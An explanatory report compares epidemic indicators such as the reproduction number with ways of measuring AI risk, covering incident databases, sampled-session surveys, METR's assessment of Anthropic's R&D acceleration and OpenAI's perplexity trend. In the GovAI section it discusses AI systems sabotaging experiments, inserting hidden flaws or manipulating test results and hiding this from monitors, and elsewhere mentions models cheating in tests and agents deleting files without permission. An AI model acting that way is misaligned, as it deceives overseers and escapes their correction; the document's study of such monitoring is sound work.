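Contact tracing during the same Ebola outbreak helps show how complete the case counts were. In Kenya, every new patient was already on a list of known contacts, which suggests that health workers were missing few cases. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the head of Africa's public health agency estimated that about 70% of new cases would have to come from known contacts before anyone could forecast the epidemic, and the country was far short of that.

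### How AI incidents reach a database

Public counts of AI incidents come mostly from news reports. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, takes submissions from the public, and human editors check that AI was sufficiently involved and that it caused harm or nearly did. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. Human checking improves the records but slows the work, and coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases.

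The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automatic monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (in which AI led to harm), hazards (in which it plausibly could) and everything else. They then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Finally, a model compares each new entry with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges those that match.

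The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to classify about 1,600 of them by cause, type of risk and severity, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?* The charts in Stanford's report and on the website Our World in Data use the same database, so a rise in all three is one piece of evidence rather than three. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing, so the figure for 2024 depends on when someone looked it up.

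### What distorts the AI counts

Journalists report what is new or striking. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted reports into 14 themes and found that the share of coverage was rising for some and falling for others. A theme's share may fall because the harm has become rarer, or because editors have lost interest in a familiar subject such as faked videos.

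Public worry can also raise the OECD's count directly, because warnings about AI qualify as hazards. In September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included an appeal by the UN's human rights chief for urgent regulation and a television interview in which Dario Amodei warned that AI agents could take over the internet. On 12 September it listed one entry about AI leaders calling for a slowdown and another about Anthropic and OpenAI agreeing to one, which look like the same story. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD accepts that later ones are likely to become separate entries, so a story that stays in the news can count several times. The monitor also counts a naval drone battle in the Black Sea the same as a list of privacy worries about a new Meta product.

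A change in counting method can look like a change in risk. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses the monitor's figures from January 2018 to October 2024, which rose from about 20 a month to a peak of 844. It treats the rise as an escalation of risk and projects more than 2,500 a month by 2030 in the worst case. But the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024, and Stanford HAI gives a peak of 435, for January 2026. The older total includes hazards, so the two figures may not cover the same things. The lower peak doesn't show that AI became half as dangerous, and the projection is weak for a similar reason, since it treats growth in news coverage as growth in incidents.

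The OECD tries to correct for attention by dividing incidents by all AI news. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI-related events was stable. By September it was reporting on the monitor's front page that the share had fallen. The share helps to show whether incidents are rising only because journalists are writing more about AI. But if incidents doubled while a wave of stories about stock prices tripled the volume of AI news, the share would fall by a third and reassure readers despite the increase in incidents.

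Published incident counts are not adjusted for how much people use AI. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% in 2025, but if people used AI twice as much that year and the detection rate did not change, incidents per use fell by 22%. A person deciding whether to rely on an AI system needs the rate per use, while a government preparing for the total damage needs the number of incidents. Neither figure can be worked out from the published counts without further assumptions.

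News reports also miss failures that no outsider sees. A job applicant whom an AI system rejects unfairly may never learn that AI was involved, and a company has little reason to announce that its model cheated in an internal test. To fill in missing details, the AI Incident Database began recording official responses from developers, as cybersecurity databases do. *From Incidents to Insights (2025)*, a study of 962 of its incidents, found very few such responses.

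### An infection survey for AI

The AI equivalent of a random infection survey would sample records of use instead of news reports. Each month, independent reviewers could draw 100,000 random sessions from the records of a widely used AI agent and look for defined problems, such as deleting files without permission. Suppose they found problems in 20 sessions, or one in 5,000. If people had run 50 million sessions that month, about 10,000 would have contained such a problem, or roughly 6,000 to 15,000 allowing for chance. A public database with 300 of these cases would include about 3% of them. If its count doubled the following month while the sampled rate stayed the same, the public would know that the reporting had changed and not the agent.

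Such a survey would measure common failures well but would be poor at finding rare ones. Even if reviewers found no cases of a problem in 100,000 sessions, there could still be as many as 1,500 among the 50 million. Reviewers would also have to agree on what they were seeing. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the harm in ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

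Researchers already have WildChat, a collection of more than a million real ChatGPT conversations. Cebrian and colleagues report that over 150,000 of them, or about 15%, contain toxic content. This percentage can be calculated because the total number of conversations is known, but the users chose to share their conversations and may differ from other users.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect figures on how many people use each AI system, how much they use it, and in which industries and places. Analysts could combine these figures with incident reports to calculate incident rates per use. If reporting were voluntary, companies on good terms with the government might provide the most data. A legal duty would give broader coverage, and the EU's AI Act provides for companies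 to report performance data and serious incidents. Privacy and trade secrets are obstacles, although analysts can anonymise the records. Models that anyone can download are harder to cover, because people can run them on their own computers and no company then has records of their use.

Mandatory reporting would raise the detection rate but not keep it constant, and companies could still report only the incidents they notice. Incident counts would probably jump in the first year of a new law even if AI had become no more dangerous, so publishers would need to mark on their charts when the law took effect.

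| Health measure | Possible AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random household survey | Review of randomly chosen sessions | Misses rare failures and privately run models |
| Share of tests positive | Share of sessions flagged for review that contain a real problem | Changes with the rule for flagging |
| Hospital admissions | Incidents with a documented injury or financial loss | Misses near-misses and hidden harm |
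| Wastewater | Searches of the internet for AI-made scams or fake videos | Hard to turn into a number of incidents |
| New cases already on a contact list | Outside reports that the company had already logged | Outsiders notice the conspicuous cases |

Comparing a company's incident log with a list of outside reports is probably the easiest way to estimate its true number of incidents, since an auditor would need only those two records. Suppose outsiders report 50 incidents involving the company's models, and its own monitoring had already caught 10 of them. That suggests the monitoring catches about 20% of incidents, so if the company has logged 200 altogether, the true total is about 1,000. It is probably higher, because outsiders tend to notice the same failures that monitoring catches most easily.

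## The reproduction number as a public indicator

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. By estimating it, epidemiologists can tell whether an epidemic is growing even if they miss nine infections in ten, as long as they keep missing the same share. In 2020 R became a headline figure in many countries. Politicians and journalists often misread it, but it was still more informative than a symbolic clock.

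### What R measures

The basic reproduction number applies to a population in which nobody is immune and people behave as usual. The effective reproduction number applies to current conditions, including immunity and any restrictions. Governments published the effective number and usually called it R.

If R is 1.2, 100 infected people infect 120 others, who then infect 144. If R is 0.8, the same 100 people infect 80 others, who then infect 64. The epidemic therefore grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. R also shows how much transmission people must prevent to stop the growth, which is half if R is 2 and three quarters if R is 4.

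Even when R is below 1, lifting restrictions can make an epidemic grow again. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* (Pellis, Birrell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a disease with a basic reproduction number of 4, which restrictions have cut to 2. If 60% of people are immune, R is 40% of 2, or 0.8, and the epidemic shrinks. Lifting the restrictions would raise R to 40% of 4, or 1.6, and the epidemic would grow again.

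### How epidemiologists estimate R

Epidemiologists rarely know who infected whom, so they compare today's infections with those of the preceding days. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, recommend a formula developed by Cori and colleagues:

R = I(t) / [w(1) × I(t − 1) + w(2) × I(t − 2) + …]

I(t) is the number of new infections on day *t*, and w(s) is the probability that *s* days separate a person's infection from an infection they cause. This gap is the generation interval. Researchers estimate it by tracing contacts, and often substitute the time between the two people's first symptoms, which is easier to observe.

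A disease might have a generation interval of one day in 20% of cases, two days in 50% and three days in 30%. If there were 100 infections three days ago, 120 two days ago and 150 yesterday, the weighted total is 0.2 × 150 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 120. If there are 180 new infections today, R is 180 divided by 120, or 1.5.

If laboratories find one infection in ten, they count 18 today against a weighted total of 12, and R is still 1.5. But if they expand testing overnight and find one infection in five, today's count is 36 and R appears to be 3. The error fades over the next few days, as counts from the expanded testing replace the older counts in the formula. Gostic and colleagues suggest flagging R as unreliable for a few weeks after any such change. They also warn that the usual uncertainty ranges are too narrow, because the methods behind them assume that laboratories find every infection.

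A wrong generation interval causes a more lasting error. In simulated epidemics, Gostic and colleagues found that too long an interval moved estimates of R away from 1, and too short an interval moved them towards 1. The errors were smallest when the true value was close to 1. R is therefore more reliable as a sign of whether an epidemic is growing than as an exact number.

### Why R does not measure speed

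At an R of 1.2, infections double every 3.8 generation intervals, which is about 19 days if the interval is 5 days and about 11 if it is 3. Starting from 1,000 infections a day, the slower epidemic would reach about 8,900 a day after 60 days and the faster one about 38,000, although both have the same R. These figures assume that every interval is the same length. In the simplest epidemic models, where intervals vary widely, the doubling times are about 17 and 10 days.

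The two epidemics differ in growth rate, the proportional change in infections per day, which is 3.7% in the slower one and 6.3% in the faster one. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R an epidemic's strength and the growth rate its speed, and argue that researchers have relied too heavily on strength.

Converting a growth rate into R also requires a generation interval, and experts chose very different ones. *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* (Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues, 2023) compared eight research teams that regularly published R for Germany. The teams assumed average intervals of 3.6 to 10.3 days. If infections double every two weeks, the shortest interval gives an R of about 1.2 and the longest about 1.7. Both are correctly above 1, but 1.7 sounds much more alarming.

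### Whether growth rates are more informative

*Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly, 2022) examines the case for using the growth rate instead of R. Analysts can estimate the growth rate from the case curve without knowing the generation interval, and can easily convert it into a doubling time.

The growth rate still depends on assumptions. Daily case counts are noisy, so analysts must first smooth them, choosing how many days to combine and how much weight to give each. Parag and colleagues point out that the weighted total in the formula for R is also a smoothed case curve, weighted by the generation interval. The two methods therefore differ mainly in whether the weights come from knowledge of the disease or from an analyst's choice.

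R is more informative than the growth rate if researchers know the generation interval accurately, because they can calculate the growth rate from R and also learn how much transmission to prevent. If they have the interval wrong, a growth rate taken directly from the case curve is the better guide. Parag and colleagues tested this on a simulated Ebola epidemic by assuming an average interval one third too short. Their estimates of R changed noticeably, but the growth rates they calculated from those estimates stayed mostly stable.

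The simulation left out some of the worst problems with real data. It treated cases and infections as the same thing, but a change in testing distorts both measures. Both are averages, which can hide a few people or events that cause a large share of infections. Neither shows how many people are infected. An R of 1 may be tolerable at 50 infections a day, but at 50,000 it means a great deal of illness for as long as it lasts.

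Parag and colleagues support publishing R together with the growth rate and the number of infections. Pellis and colleagues prefer the growth rate for judging how fast an epidemic is moving and whether a restriction has had a visible effect, because R requires an extra modelling step and responds more slowly. However, R is easier to explain to the public because of its threshold at 1. A doubling time is also easy to understand while an epidemic is growing, but it approaches infinity as growth stops and has to be replaced by a halving time once infections start to fall.

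### Germany's jump to 2.88

Chancellor Angela Merkel repeatedly said that Germany needed to keep R below 1, according to CNN (2020). The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, put R at 1.79 on Saturday 20 June 2020 and at 2.88 the next day. DW reported that the institute mainly blamed outbreaks in a single state, North Rhine-Westphalia. At one meat-processing plant there, over 1,300 employees had caught the virus.

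One factory could have this effect because Germany had so few cases elsewhere. The institute's method essentially compared new cases over four days with those over the previous four. In a country with a steady 200 cases a day, an outbreak that adds 1,300 cases raises the four-day total from 800 to 2,100 and R from 1 to 2.6. In a country with 5,000 cases a day, the same outbreak would raise R only to 1.07.

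The fall after such a jump can be just as misleading. Once the period with 2,100 cases becomes the earlier one, a return to 800 gives an R of 0.38, even though nothing has changed outside the factory. Germany's R had fallen to 0.72 by 25 June, according to investingLive (2020). The institute also published a steadier version averaged over seven days, which rose to 2.03 on the Sunday and was still at 1.17 on 25 June.

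The national figure of 2.88 was too low for the factory, where the virus had spread much faster, and too high for the rest of Germany, where cases may have been falling. The institute did not expect a nationwide increase, SABC News reported. But the jump reflected a real outbreak, and the authorities imposed a local lockdown. Dismissing the number as a statistical accident would have been a mistake, because an earlier outbreak in the Austrian ski resort of Ischgl had helped to spread the virus across Europe, as an article in The Conversation noted.

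Small case numbers made R even less reliable in individual states. *Veröffentlichung des R-Wertes für SARS-CoV-2 in den Bundesländern* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020) gives estimates for 25 April, when R was 0.75 nationally but 2.5 in the state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. The state had only about 10 new cases, and the uncertainty range ran from 1.1 to 4.8. Two days earlier, its R had been 1.0. Bavaria had a lower R, 0.8, but nearly three times as many new cases per resident. In the same document, the German government sensibly described a high R as a reason to look more closely, but not as a sufficient basis for a decision.

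Berlin's COVID-19 traffic-light system had a separate light for each of three indicators. According to SenGPG's *COVID-19 im Land Berlin* (2020), the light for the reproduction number (R) turned yellow at 1.1 and red at 1.2. The thresholds for new infections were 20 and 30 per 100,000 residents, and those for the share of intensive-care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients were 15% and 25%. A resident who saw a red light for R and a green one for intensive care could tell that the epidemic was growing from a low level.

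### Delays and disagreements

R was already out of date when people read it. Pellis and colleagues put the average time from infection to hospital at about ten days, and from infection to death at about three weeks, so estimates based on hospital and death records cannot reflect the latest changes. From March 2021, Britain's modellers calculated R for a date two weeks in the past. If R is 1.2 and the generation interval is 5 days, infections rise by two thirds in those two weeks.

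The newest estimates were also the least stable. Brockhaus and colleagues compared each team's original estimates with its estimates for the same dates 70 days later. For recent dates, estimates from the research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich later crossed 1, the line between growth and decline, more than a third of the time. Many of these changes were small corrections to values very close to 1, and Jülich's uncertainty ranges usually included both growth and decline. But in these cases, anyone who looked only at the central estimate would have got the direction wrong.

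On 27 October 2020 the governor of Bavaria, Markus Söder, cited an R of 0.57 for his state, and opposition politicians demanded looser restrictions. The Robert Koch Institute's figure for that day was 0.9. Over four generation intervals, infections would fall by 89% at an R of 0.57 but by 34% at 0.9. Söder's figure came from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, which used the longest generation interval of the eight teams that Brockhaus and colleagues compared. That probably explains part of the gap, since a longer interval lowers estimates that are below 1. Brockhaus and colleagues could investigate such differences because both institutions had published their methods. They found that choices such as the interval and the source of data affected the estimates at least as much as the statistical approach did.

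People could also take the threshold too literally. In June 2020 one British model estimated R at 1.01 for North West England, and officials used the estimate to justify keeping schools closed in Greater Manchester. According to Pellis and colleagues, the model gave a 51% probability that R was above 1, so the epidemic was almost as likely to be shrinking as growing. Hospital occupancy and the number of infections would have been better grounds for deciding whether to reopen the schools.

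### Britain's sum and Britain's range

On 10 May 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson introduced a five-step COVID alert level on television, with a graphic that gave the formula "COVID alert level = R (rate of infection) + number of infections". Ahuja's *Boris Johnson’s Covid-19 threat alert system is a parody of mathematical precision* calls the formula "number theatre" and reports that about 27 million people saw it.

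Another article in The Conversation explained why adding R to the number of infections makes no sense. R is a pure number of around 1, while infections are a count of people and run into the thousands. With 4,000 new infections, an R of 0.7 gives an alert level of 4,000.7 and an R of 3 gives 4,003. Both are far above the top of the one-to-five scale, and the result barely changes when a shrinking epidemic becomes a fast-growing one.

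Multiplying R by the number of new infections would at least have produced a meaningful figure, the number of people they will go on to infect. If 4,000 people are newly infected, they will infect about 2,800 others at an R of 0.7 and 12,000 at an R of 3. Prospect's *What exactly is the R number and how useful is it?* (2020) fairly observed that the slogan did name the two most relevant factors. The problem was that the government presented a judgement based on both as if it were a calculation.

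Britain handled the publication of R itself much better. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes how several groups submitted estimates every week and met to discuss their differences. They excluded a model only if it had a clear error or behaved in a way that epidemiology could not justify. They gave the remaining models equal weight and published a range instead of a single figure, rounded outwards to one decimal place, so 0.83 to 1.04 would become 0.8 to 1.1.

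The value of using several models was clear in September 2021. Models based on recorded cases put R between 0.98 and 1.15, suggesting a growing epidemic, while those based on hospital data put it between 0.80 and 0.93, suggesting a shrinking one. Schools had just reopened, and hospital data can miss growth among children because few of them become seriously ill. The disagreement may therefore have been useful evidence of who was catching the virus, but the public could not see it in a single combined range.

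Manley and colleagues found that other ways of weighting the models gave similar ranges, and that the result was robust with more than five models. They could not show that the range was correct, because nobody can observe R directly, even afterwards. During the Delta and Omicron waves, their estimates of R tracked the rates of change in cases, hospital admissions and deaths after they shifted the series by up to 18 days. Some agreement was inevitable, since many of the models used those same data.

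### Which of R's advantages an AI indicator can have

R met four conditions that the symbolic clocks do not. It was a defined quantity, infections grew when it was above 1 and shrank when it was below 1, different teams could estimate it from different data, and hospital admissions and deaths followed changes in it within weeks. Two kinds of AI indicator meet some of these conditions.

| Condition | R | Rate of problems in randomly chosen AI sessions | Probability of an AI catastrophe |
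|---|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | Infections caused per infected person | Yes, if reviewers agree on what counts as a problem | Yes, if the forecast fixes the event and the date |
| Meaningful threshold | 1, between growth and decline | None in nature, but a regulator could set a limit | Depends on the cost and benefit of a precaution |
| Independent estimates | Models based on cases, admissions or surveys | Yes, if several reviewers can draw their own samples | Many forecasters, but largely the same evidence |
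| Outcomes within weeks | Admissions and deaths | Later samples and reports of losses | No |

A definition is the easiest of these to copy, and some forecasts of AI catastrophes already define the event by a death toll and a date. The Bavarian episode shows that publishers also need to name their method, because two institutions can use the same term and the same day's data and still produce numbers that support different policies.

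R has a natural threshold because infections cause more infections. Such a threshold is much harder to find for AI risk. A malicious AI program that copied itself from computer to computer would have a literal reproduction number, and AI systems that help build their successors could create another kind of feedback. But nothing in particular happens when a benchmark score passes 50 or the probability of a catastrophe passes 1%. A government can choose such a figure as a trigger for action, but it should justify the choice by weighing the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, not by presenting the figure as a fact about AI.

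Independent estimates of AI risk would require independent data. Britain's modellers could compare hospital records with test results, but the records of how people use an AI model usually belong to one company. Outsiders can check for errors by running the same benchmark on the same model and comparing their scores, but this does not show whether the benchmark measures danger.

Early outcomes gave R much of its credibility. In Spain, according to *Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves*, both R and the growth rate signalled most waves of hospital admissions and deaths several weeks before the number of cases did. Admissions and deaths could not verify an exact value of R, and beliefs about infectiousness can change people's behaviour and therefore the outcome. But if R had stayed well above 1 for months while infections and admissions kept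 falling, epidemiologists would have known that something was wrong. Early outcomes could similarly test a monthly rate of AI agents deleting files without permission, but not a forecast of catastrophe by 2050.

An AI indicator could also distinguish between risk with and without safeguards, just as one can distinguish between an epidemic's spread with and without restrictions. If people approve every important action an AI agent takes, a low rate of harm is partly due to their vigilance. Publishers could report how often the agent attempts something harmful as well as how often it succeeds, to give readers some idea of what might happen if companies stopped requiring human approval.

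Even an AI indicator that met all four conditions might not measure the risk of a catastrophe. Epidemiologists knew roughly what share of infected people would need hospital care and how soon, so they could estimate how many beds a rise in infections would require. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is given a certain number of deleted files or ignored instructions, or even whether more of these incidents mean a higher risk.

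## Measuring how far AI speeds up its own development

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results when developing new models. If better models speed up this work enough, each advance could lead to further advances, much as infections cause more infections. The strength of this feedback is the closest AI counterpart to an epidemic's reproduction number, and several groups have tried to measure it.

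### The feedback threshold

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. In a 2025 piece for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Daniel Eth explored whether better software alone could make progress faster and faster, without extra computing power ("compute").

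AI can speed up its own development without making progress accelerate, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and each improvement takes more work than the last. Suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and each doubling in the efficiency of AI software doubles the research that AI can do in a month. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second will take 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third less than 7. If each takes three times as much work, the second and third will take 18 and 27 months. Doublings get faster only if each takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

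Researchers often state the same condition in terms of the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1. They are about 1.7 in the first example and 0.6 in the second.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, which makes acceleration harder to achieve. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, cites a rough formula in which the speed of research equals labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour while compute stays fixed then makes research only 1.46 times as fast. In the first example, the second doubling would take 12.3 months instead of 9, and the acceleration would disappear. Whether AI progress accelerates can therefore depend on the exponent, which nobody knows precisely.

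### How far the likeness to R goes

Returns to research and R, the reproduction number of an epidemic, both have a threshold at 1, and neither measures how fast the process runs. The effects of outside influences can also be mistaken for either one. A country's cases can rise because more infected travellers arrive, even if R is below 1. AI progress can likewise accelerate because a company buys compute faster or hires more people.

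An epidemic with an R below 1 dies out, but AI with returns below 1 keeps improving at a slowing pace. A low reading would therefore be much less reassuring for AI, since slowing progress can still produce dangerous models.

The returns are also much harder to estimate than the spread of a disease. Epidemiologists could study thousands of infections that had already caused others, but no company has yet handed its whole research process to AI. The time between infections depended partly on biology, while the time between generations of models may shrink as AI takes over more of the work. Capability, unlike infections, has no natural unit, so a claim that it is growing twice as fast depends on the scale used to measure it.

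### What GovAI would track

Benchmarks measure what AI could do in a laboratory, but not how much research it does there. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes 14 metrics to help fill this gap. Six of them show the range.

| Metric | What a company would record | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
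| Researchers' time | Hours spent on activities such as writing code or reviewing AI's work, sorted by software | New company priorities |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | The price of chips |
| Compute allocation | Compute used by internal AI agents, by training and by customers | Customer demand, more efficient models |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage experiments, insert hidden flaws or manipulate test results | Better or worse detection |
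| Oversight retrospectives | Share of sampled AI work that has defects, by how closely people reviewed it | The definition of a defect |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take with and without human approval | Approvals that become a formality |

A company that spends $6 billion of its $8 billion research budget on compute has a capital share of 75%. If chip prices rise by 20% and the company buys the same number of chips, its capital share rises to 78%, although AI does no more of the research than before.

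Some of the metrics are more informative in combination. Like public incident counts, the count of subversion incidents leaves out those that go undetected, and this problem is worse here because an AI system may try to hide what it did. Chan and colleagues also propose experiments in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research and records how often its monitoring detects the attempt. If the monitoring detects 60% of planted attempts and has logged 12 real ones, the true number is about 20. It may be higher, since a model that chooses to sabotage something may be more careful than one acting on instructions.

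Even accurate metrics could give little warning of a large acceleration. AI might do nearly all of the research while one human task, such as choosing the overall research direction, limits the pace. Automating that last task could greatly accelerate progress but barely change the metrics. The number of researchers could rise until shortly before full automation, because human work becomes more valuable while research still depends on it.

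Anthropic's snapshot of its own research in September 2026 covered the share of research led by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. The share led by AI depends heavily on what "led" means. The survey of major decisions that Chan and colleagues propose includes cases where AI suggested the options that people chose from, and cases where people adopted AI's recommendations almost unchanged. A company that counts both as led by AI will report a much higher share than one that counts only the second. The commentator Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that its model Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. That date would move if Anthropic changed its definition of "led".

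### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Using a standard economic model, Kwa estimated that this might raise researchers' output to 2.8 times the old level (the square root of 8) if they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. The estimate barely changes if coding is a better or worse substitute for other work than the model assumes. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

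AI also tends to write longer code. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for this would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the estimate of researchers' output to between 1.8 and 2.1 times the old level. People may also ask AI for programs they would never have thought worth writing themselves. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Using the formula that includes compute, this means overall progress is about 1.7 times as fast.

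These are Kwa's assumptions, and some colleagues disagree with them. They could also be too low, because AI helps with more than coding. The trend in lines of code is stronger evidence than the level. Lines per person rose to 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so AI's tendency to write longer code probably explains little of the later growth.

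Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of four times their normal output when using AI. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the company framed the questions. In METR's randomised trial (2025), experienced developers believed that AI made them faster, but they took 19% longer on tasks when they could use it.

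That result applies to the AI of early 2025, and newer models have made it hard to repeat the experiment. When METR (2026) ran a larger trial, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR takes donations but no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

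Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models' results on many benchmarks on a single scale. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

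Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Perhaps the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, making the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or perhaps other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, making Anthropic's look weaker by comparison. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so public releases alone would have shown a smaller acceleration.

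The result also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, found that progress had already accelerated around 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's baseline includes part of that faster period, so an earlier baseline would probably have given a higher ratio. The 2024 acceleration also shows that a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing the research.

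METR therefore had to separate AI's contribution from other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into an estimate that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8.

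Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, and METR kept the right to disclose that it had been asked to redact material. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

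### What a doubling would imply

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute growth hasn't changed, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

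Better methods depend on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3 for that improvement and gets 4 to 9 times as much labour, or perhaps 10 times after allowing for discoveries becoming harder. The formula that Kwa cites requires only 3.5 times as much labour for a doubling. With estimates ranging from 3.5 to 10, we can infer little from a figure for overall progress about how much research AI is doing.

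A doubling in the pace of progress also doesn't show that the feedback has passed its threshold, because a one-off increase in labour can raise the pace without causing it to keep rising. Davidson thinks METR's result shows that better AI adds more research labour than he had expected. The result also counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, since progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that bottlenecks will appear once progress is several times as fast as today. METR foresaw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

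Davidson concludes that self-sustaining acceleration has become more likely but is far from certain. Lifland and colleagues are more confident, and now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Both positions rely heavily on METR's assessment of a single company, so neither independently confirms that assessment.

### The break in OpenAI's loss

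OpenAI has published a different, internal measurement. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts, and falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the words that come next. Perplexity expresses loss as a number of equally likely choices, so a model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

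Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should adopt perplexity as a shared measure, and released OpenAI's own record. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

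The measure has advantages because the test stayed the same throughout and prediction can keep improving after models reach the top score on a benchmark. But the faster period covers less than a year, and outsiders can't repeat the test on OpenAI's private code.

The fast fall in loss could also come from OpenAI catching up after earlier problems, rather than from AI improving itself. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of human ideas at once and then used compute that it had not been able to exploit, the loss would fall quickly for a while. The fall should then slow once OpenAI has caught up, so a fast decline that continued through several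 more generations of models would count against this explanation.

Loss also misses much of what makes recent models capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

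The two kinds of measurement also disagree about 2026, when the trend in OpenAI's loss breaks sharply but the ECI's does not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone confirms an explanation, "seven times faster" is best read as a description of how OpenAI's models predict code, not of the speed of AI progress in general.

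### When acceleration is dangerous

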